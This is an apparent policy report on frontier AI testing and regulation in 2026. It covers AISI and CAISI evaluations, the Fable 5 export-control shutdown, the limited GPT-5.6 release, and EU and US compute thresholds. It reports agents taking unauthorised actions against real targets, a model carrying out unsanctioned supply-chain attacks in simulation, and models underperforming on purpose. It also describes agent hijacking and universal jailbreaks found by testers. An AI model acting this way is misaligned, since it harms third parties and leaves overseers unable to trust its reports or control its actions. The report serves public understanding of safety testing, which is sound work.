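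The AI Security Institute (AISI) contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). While the highest-risk cyber tests were on hold, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model and released it.

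### From a finding to a fix

Testing institutes usually report a finding to the developer first. In 2025, CAISI's researchers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI agent that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws. The researchers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique, which corrupts the information an agent uses to decide what to do next. This attack took over another user's agent about 50% of the time, according to the security news site CyberScoop. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

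Between May and August that year, AISI tried to get OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent to help with biological weapons despite their safeguards. OpenAI helped by supplying prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

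With this access, the testers could see which layer had failed, whereas an outsider who gets a harmful answer from the public product knows only that the system as a whole failed. Anthropic gave the British and American institutes similar access to Claude's safeguards, and they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic judged the problem too deep to patch and restructured the safeguards instead.

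In all these cases, the testers had found a fault and the developer had good reason to repair it. An institute has more difficulty influencing a developer when it finds only that a model is very capable. There may be nothing to fix, and the developer has to weigh the case for delaying or restricting the release against the revenue it would lose and the benefits honest users would miss. CAISI and AISI can advise the developer, but neither can block a release.

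Neither CAISI nor the AI Security Institute (AISI) is trying to acquire the power to impose requirements on developers. NIST describes CAISI's aim as "voluntary product improvements". AISI disclaims any attempt to impose requirements in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wants to turn its testing experience into recommended practices, which could later become formal technical standards. Developers may be more willing to share unprotected models and internal documents with a tester that cannot punish them. But the tester also has to keep their goodwill, because a company that resents a report can decline to provide its next model.

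Institutes also share their findings with officials who have other responsibilities. In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which it set up in November 2024 with members from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the National Institutes of Health. These experts can take part in the tests and give regular feedback. A nuclear laboratory can tell whether a model's answer about weapons is useful. If a cybersecurity agency learns of a new ability early, it can start protecting its own networks before criminals have the model. AISI has a similar relationship with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped it secure its systems after the July incident.

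### What AISI has told the public

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. This is still its most recent report of this kind.

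In cybersecurity, the best models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks, compared with just over a tenth in early 2024. During 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete some tasks normally requiring more than ten years' experience. AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could finish alone was doubling about every eight months.

In a biology experiment, AISI found that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. It also found that leading models beat PhD-level experts at diagnosing problems with laboratory experiments. Neither result shows that a novice could make a virus, because a good plan does not give someone the skill to carry it out, but both concern steps at which an untrained person might otherwise give up.

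Safeguards had improved unevenly. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took its experts about 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. This roughly 40-fold increase in effort would deter a casual attacker much more than a determined one.

In simplified, controlled tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, the success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, by the law firm CMS, notes that models could deliberately underperform when testers told them to, but that there was no evidence at that stage that they did so spontaneously. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour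 in the institute's tests.

By August 2026, a reader who relied on the December report would have underestimated models' abilities and had too favourable a picture of their behaviour. In May, AISI had reported that the doubling time for cyber tasks had become shorter and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had by then become the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end. The incident in which agents acted against real targets followed in July.

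In its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the government promised to use the report to inform policy decisions and guide work with developers. Trends suit that purpose better than a score for one model because laws and budgets have to last for years. If task length doubles every eight months, it grows about eightfold in two years, and a shorter doubling time means faster growth. However, the projection's reliability depends on the tasks used to measure the trend, and AISI describes its set of cyber tasks as narrow.

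Published findings can also qualify a developer's public claims. On 28 September AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, whereas OpenAI's tests had shown Astra behaving better than its predecessor. Both results can be true, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. But AISI's finding appeared 25 days after the release, too late for customers who had already started using the model.

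### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's most prominent public reports have been about Chinese models. CAISI doesn't need an agreement with the developers to test these models, because the developers publish the weights and anyone can run them. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 required CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek at the end of September.

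CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks and ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers instead of through DeepSeek's service.

| What CAISI compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
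| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American models |
| Jailbreaks | With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, the American models with 8% |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives |

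In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This is useful evidence for a company choosing a model to run its customer service. The jailbreak figure is less informative about what attackers gain, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. A high refusal rate would therefore have protected against careless users more than against skilled ones.

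Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The software developer Eric Hartford objected that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in the models, and that the report treated ordinary weaknesses of open models as a foreign threat. CAISI's measurements could be accurate even if Hartford is right about the framing. The choice of comparisons matters more, because the most striking security figures come from R1-0528, which was no longer DeepSeek's newest model. To tell whether openness or nationality explains the gap, readers would need to see each Chinese model compared with an American open model of similar age and ability.

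CAISI and AISI jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026. In a preliminary assessment, they found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. AISI had also found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. That gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

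If an open model with the same ability will appear within about half a year, a developer or government that restricts a closed model mainly gives defenders that long to repair their software. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and the gap may not hold for the next generation of models.

CAISI's findings may also affect what the government buys. CAISI has an agreement on federal purchasing with the General Services Administration, the agency that arranges many of the government's contracts. If an evaluation shows that a model is easy to hijack, an agency can choose another model without needing the power to ban the first. The prospect of losing federal contracts may also persuade developers to follow advice they would otherwise have ignored.

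### The American reports stop

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to several people familiar with the matter cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). The Associated Press confirmed in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and reported that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared on AISI's website in July.

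Testing institutes can reasonably keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a system could help an attacker, and criminals could use a ranking of models by hacking skill to choose which one to try first. These risks justify removing details or delaying publication until someone has fixed the flaw, but they don't justify withholding every result, since AISI publishes general findings about the same kinds of model.

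Without public reports, legislators and customers have to rely more on developers' own accounts. If institutes publish results only for foreign models, the public also gets a one-sided view. The DeepSeek evaluation at least let readers compare American and Chinese models on the same tests.

CAISI's management has been unsettled too. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was filling in. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

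Some critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money, which OpenAI has also urged policymakers to provide. Regular publication would make political interference easier to detect, because outside researchers could repeat some of the tests on released models and notice if the official results looked too favourable.

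### Who tests first?

On 24 September Politico, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted another reason, "Because they're American companies".

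The security argument has some force. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it is another place it might leak from, and the agencies that defend American networks would want a head start. AISI's incident in July had shown that a testing institute can lose control of an experiment, but similar incidents had happened at American companies, and the request did not depend on how secure AISI's systems were.

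If the institutes test in sequence and the developer has already fixed its release date, every week of American review leaves one less week for the British tests, and testers drop the slow methods first. The United States would also be worse off, because AISI has more money than CAISI and had often tested alongside it. Two teams working separately can catch each other's mistakes, but they need the model early enough for the developer to act on what they find.

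On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported this the next day and described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Neither the administration nor the two companies had responded to requests for comment.

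After the reversal, the companies were free to share their models with AISI but were not required to. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September episode as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for British testing.

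## How did test results lead the US government to restrict models in 2026?

Before June 2026, the US government tested AI models and advised their developers. That month it used export controls against a model for the first time, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Officials acted both times because they were concerned about the models' cybersecurity capabilities.

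### From Mythos Preview to Executive Order 14409

The new policy began with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April because it was good at turning software flaws into attacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked closely from late April with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies while they developed what became Executive Order 14409.

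Less than two weeks before President Trump signed the order on 2 June, he postponed a ceremony for a similar one because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien wrote. Officials had also considered a 90-day review of each model, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, but the signed order asks for 30 days at most.

Under Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, agencies set a threshold on the classified tests of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers may not see how their own models scored.

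A participating developer can ask officials whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. The terms cover confidentiality, security against hackers and insiders, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The public gets access after the partners, and the order doesn't limit how much later that can be.

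Only cyber ability counts towards designation, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

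Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This does not stop officials from restricting models using powers they have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5, for general use, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

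The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests that look like harmful cybersecurity work. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Programmers doing legitimate work would be refused more often, but a jailbreak that got only slightly past the classifiers would unlock nothing worse than routine work.

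Within three days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Commerce Department responded with a letter, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The letter ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

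The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, require a single company to get a licence without the usual public rulemaking. The bureau had used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. It is doubtful that they can restrict an online AI service, because a user abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export rules have treated cloud computing as a service they do not cover. It also calls it odd that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country.

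The government could argue that access to a model amounts to an export because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay does not accept this argument, because the rules for exports inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive on similar grounds, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

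### What did Amazon's report show?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the government used the controls as a last resort, after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

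Anthropic thought the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and it tested less capable models to support this. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the one exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

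The government was concerned with absolute ability, since Fable 5 could write code that exploited a flaw once somebody got past its safeguards. Anthropic argued from marginal risk, saying that this jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that other models did not already offer. Both can be right, but marginal risk seems the better guide to what to do about the outputs in Amazon's report. A Chinese model produced them equally well, so cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 could not keep that ability from them.

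A better argument for officials was that the report was also evidence about the safeguards. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. If one method of prompting got past the classifiers, a variation might unlock abilities that no weaker model has. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not rule this out, because it covers only the tasks in the report. Anthropic also does not say how it prompted the weaker models, which matters because it is easier for a model to find a flaw when it is shown the faulty piece of code than when it must search a large program.

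In response to the worry about safeguards, Anthropic says the method reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities. It adds that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the model was then three weeks old and the public had been able to use it for about three days.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

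Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. The controls ended four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure does not predict how well the classifier would block new methods. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could produce the same results. Opus 4.8 may therefore still give users the help that led to the shutdown, unless its own safeguards prevent it.

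Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The administration told CAISI to stop publishing its capability reports the same month, so Anthropic's account is the only public source for this finding. If that account is accurate, the original safeguards were also strong, which weakens the technical case for the shutdown.

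Besides the classifier, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls. Mythos 5 would stay with approved American organisations. Anthropic also lists commitments to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, and provide computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The Atlantic Council objects that the two sides negotiated the terms privately, which leaves the next company without guidance.

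### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was harder to settle because AI companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a shared scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria, two about what an attacker gains and two about how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

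| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes users far beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks | Probably low: it exposed several flaws, but Anthropic found only routine defensive work |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs little skill and works on the first or second try | Uncertain: Fable 5 wrote one exploit, but Anthropic does not say how much effort this took |
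| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known or easy to find | Low while the report stayed private, since specialists had found it |

On this reading the jailbreak was not severe. Officials who believed they had seen a working cyber weapon would presumably have scored it higher for weaponisation, and perhaps for capability gain. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have had to say which criterion they disagreed about, and they could have checked some of the answers by experiment within a day or two.

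However, a government that adopts the scale accepts a large part of Anthropic's argument, because the first criterion measures marginal risk. The same jailbreak will also score lower as stronger models become widely available, even though an attacker could do as much damage with it as before. And the scale rates only jailbreaks that somebody has found, so it leaves out the concern that a worse one would be easy to find.

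Anthropic has not explained how to combine the four scores. If they are averaged, a jailbreak that greatly helps experts but takes months of skilled work to find might get a middling score, even though a foreign intelligence service could have both the experts and the time. The proposal is also vague about what should follow from a score. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and a government would want to act well before that point. Anthropic says it expects to revise the scale.

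### GPT-5.6

The same concerns arose about OpenAI's next model before Anthropic's dispute was over. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners and would approve access "customer by customer". The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

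The preview began two days later. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved for it, and that the government approved roughly 100 companies and federal agencies for Mythos 5 on the same day. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. It said it accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general release but did not want them to become the long-term default, because they kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems.

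OpenAI's own framework did not require such a restriction. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the flagship model, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not complete a working exploit chain without human help. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the framework's Critical threshold. The company had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

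Other results may explain why US officials were nervous. On ExploitBench, which OpenAI later used to test Astra, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as much output. Mythos Preview's abilities had prompted the executive order, and OpenAI was about to make Sol available to everyone. The order had told officials to write a threshold for covered models, but the threshold was not due until 1 August, so they had to decide without it.

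US officials cleared GPT-5.6 in early July after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI's executives, according to Axios reporting cited in Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If the changes fixed real weaknesses, the two-week wait was worthwhile, but outsiders would need to know what had changed to judge that.

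Officials were concerned about how people might misuse a capable model. During the incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later in July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The tests ran without some of the usual safety filters, but officials had cleared both models weeks earlier. A review that concentrates on hacking ability can easily miss a model's tendency to hack the wrong target.

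### The August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials reviewed the text with a group that also included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, Nolan reports. The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

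People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). They said it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the 30-day review, during which the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

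Excluding open models is awkward for a policy about hacking, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. The Chinese open models that worry Washington come from developers who would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review anyway. American developers of open models might benefit from having fewer obstacles, but some told Nolan they feared the exclusion would hurt them, because customers may prefer a closed model that looks government-approved. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework's text published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

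At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This lets the government test roughly what customers will use, but a company may already have used the model internally for months, and a serious finding would arrive when delay is most expensive. The framework may partly address internal use, since it reportedly limits employees' access during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would cover internal use, which many earlier proposals ignored, though only for the last 30 days.

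Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner still listed this as an open question in October, after the administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers and then reversed the request.

### What the records request revealed

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the arrangement. It sued on 1 September. Writing on its behalf, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public.

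The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding every page, though it supplied an index describing each record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index.

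The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The first was sent the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began and Mythos 5 partly returned. Officials were therefore approving customers by name more than a month before finishing the framework, and were still doing so two weeks after OpenAI released Astra. The index does not show which models the messages concerned.

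The last record is a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, after Trump had postponed the signing. The government cites it as the record covering the framework's legal basis. According to the index, it includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Protect Democracy had asked for any record identifying the legal authority, so the search apparently found no separate opinion and no statute written for the purpose.

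Astra's release in September fits the same pattern but does not confirm that the framework was used. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra's cyber abilities and safeguards in detail but does not mention a government review or a designation by the NSA. OpenAI had its own reasons to release Astra in stages, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the plan came from the government.

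### Is this licensing without a statute?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that the administration's steps amount to licensing. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together they let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the company may release it to the public, a power Congress has not explicitly given it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also sees a "de facto licensing regime", which he expects to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy.

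The administration responds that the framework is voluntary and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. It describes the export controls as an emergency measure against one company that would not cooperate. OpenAI's statement partly supports the claim that the framework is voluntary, since the company described the limits on GPT-5.6 as a request and gave its own reasons for agreeing.

Whether a request is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the government then used an export-control order to force it to act. That case concerned a model already on sale with a known jailbreak, so it does not show how officials would treat a company that only skipped the 30-day review. OpenAI still had good reason to notice it, because the government made its request less than two weeks later. According to the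 Mondaq analysis, participation is likely to become close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

Conner goes too far in calling the export controls a stark contradiction of the order, because the clause against licensing covers only section 3. That narrow scope also means the clause gives developers only limited reassurance, since the government can comply with it and still stop a release by other means. The order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

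Critics see favouritism as the main danger of an unwritten system. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts do not prove that officials acted out of hostility, since the evidence from Amazon was real and Fable 5 had only just come out. But published criteria would make it possible to check whether the government would have treated another company's model the same way. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other.

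Hardly anyone in the dispute opposes any government power to stop a dangerous model. Days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, provided there were protections against political favouritism. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any emergency order, which would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Under this proposal, Anthropic could have appealed against the finding instead of negotiating in private. Members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject.

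### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. If the NSA published its test tasks, solutions could end up in training data, and a developer that wanted to avoid designation could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Thieves would know where to look for an unreleased model if the list of organisations holding it were public. The government also argues that it compiled the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes, and companies would be less willing to supply these if competitors could later read them.

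These reasons for secrecy are much stronger for the test tasks and the customers' names than for the rules. OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical cyber ability without showing attackers how to carry out an attack, and the government could describe its own threshold in similar terms. The Atlantic Council accepts that technical details may have to stay classified but wants public criteria, since no company can plan around a standard it cannot see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessors and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

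The government has also changed its explanation for keeping the framework private. In August a White House official said that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document merely because it was unclassified. By the end of October the government was withholding it on national security grounds, arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage", although it had gone through the text at a meeting with AI companies almost three months earlier. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

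## How do EU and US state laws use evaluation results?

The US federal framework is voluntary and secret, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have published binding rules for frontier developers, although the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 2027. These laws require a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, handle the results under a policy it writes itself, and report some of what it finds. None sets a score at which a model fails. The laws differ mainly in who sees the results and whether a regulator can overrule the developer.

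### Why the laws count computation

Legislators needed a definition of frontier models that they could apply before any testing, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. California's compute threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine sets of rules, traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

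A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just under the EU threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the EU presumes systemic risk. The same model would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. The formula covers only the main training run, but both laws also count later stages. Another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the model trained on 15 trillion tokens to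 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold.

A developer can estimate this number before training begins and so know whether the law will apply. Test scores are available much later and depend on how hard the testers try, so a company could try less hard in order to escape regulation. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, reflects similar concerns. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

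Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold exempts most small firms. SB 53 also considers revenue, and its heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the two thresholds together are meant to cover the riskiest models without burdening smaller companies.

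But computation is only a proxy for ability. A Carnegie Endowment analysis from July 2025 notes that compute thresholds can miss smaller models that gain worrying abilities through more efficient training. They also miss improvements made after training. Goemans and colleagues describe a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini once researchers found a better way to use computing power on each answer. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. In a narrow field, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, which neither law's threshold would catch, might therefore do as well as one trained with 10²⁶.

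The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the AI Act, include the model's size, its number of users, and the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, taking into account how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use. A strong result on a hacking test could therefore lead the Commission to designate a small model. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and test results are the obvious evidence for this.

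California has no equivalent. Its Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and the legislature would have to amend the law to adopt it. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The legislature acknowledged the gap in the law in SB 53's findings, saying that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and calling for further legislation.

### What a developer must do in the EU

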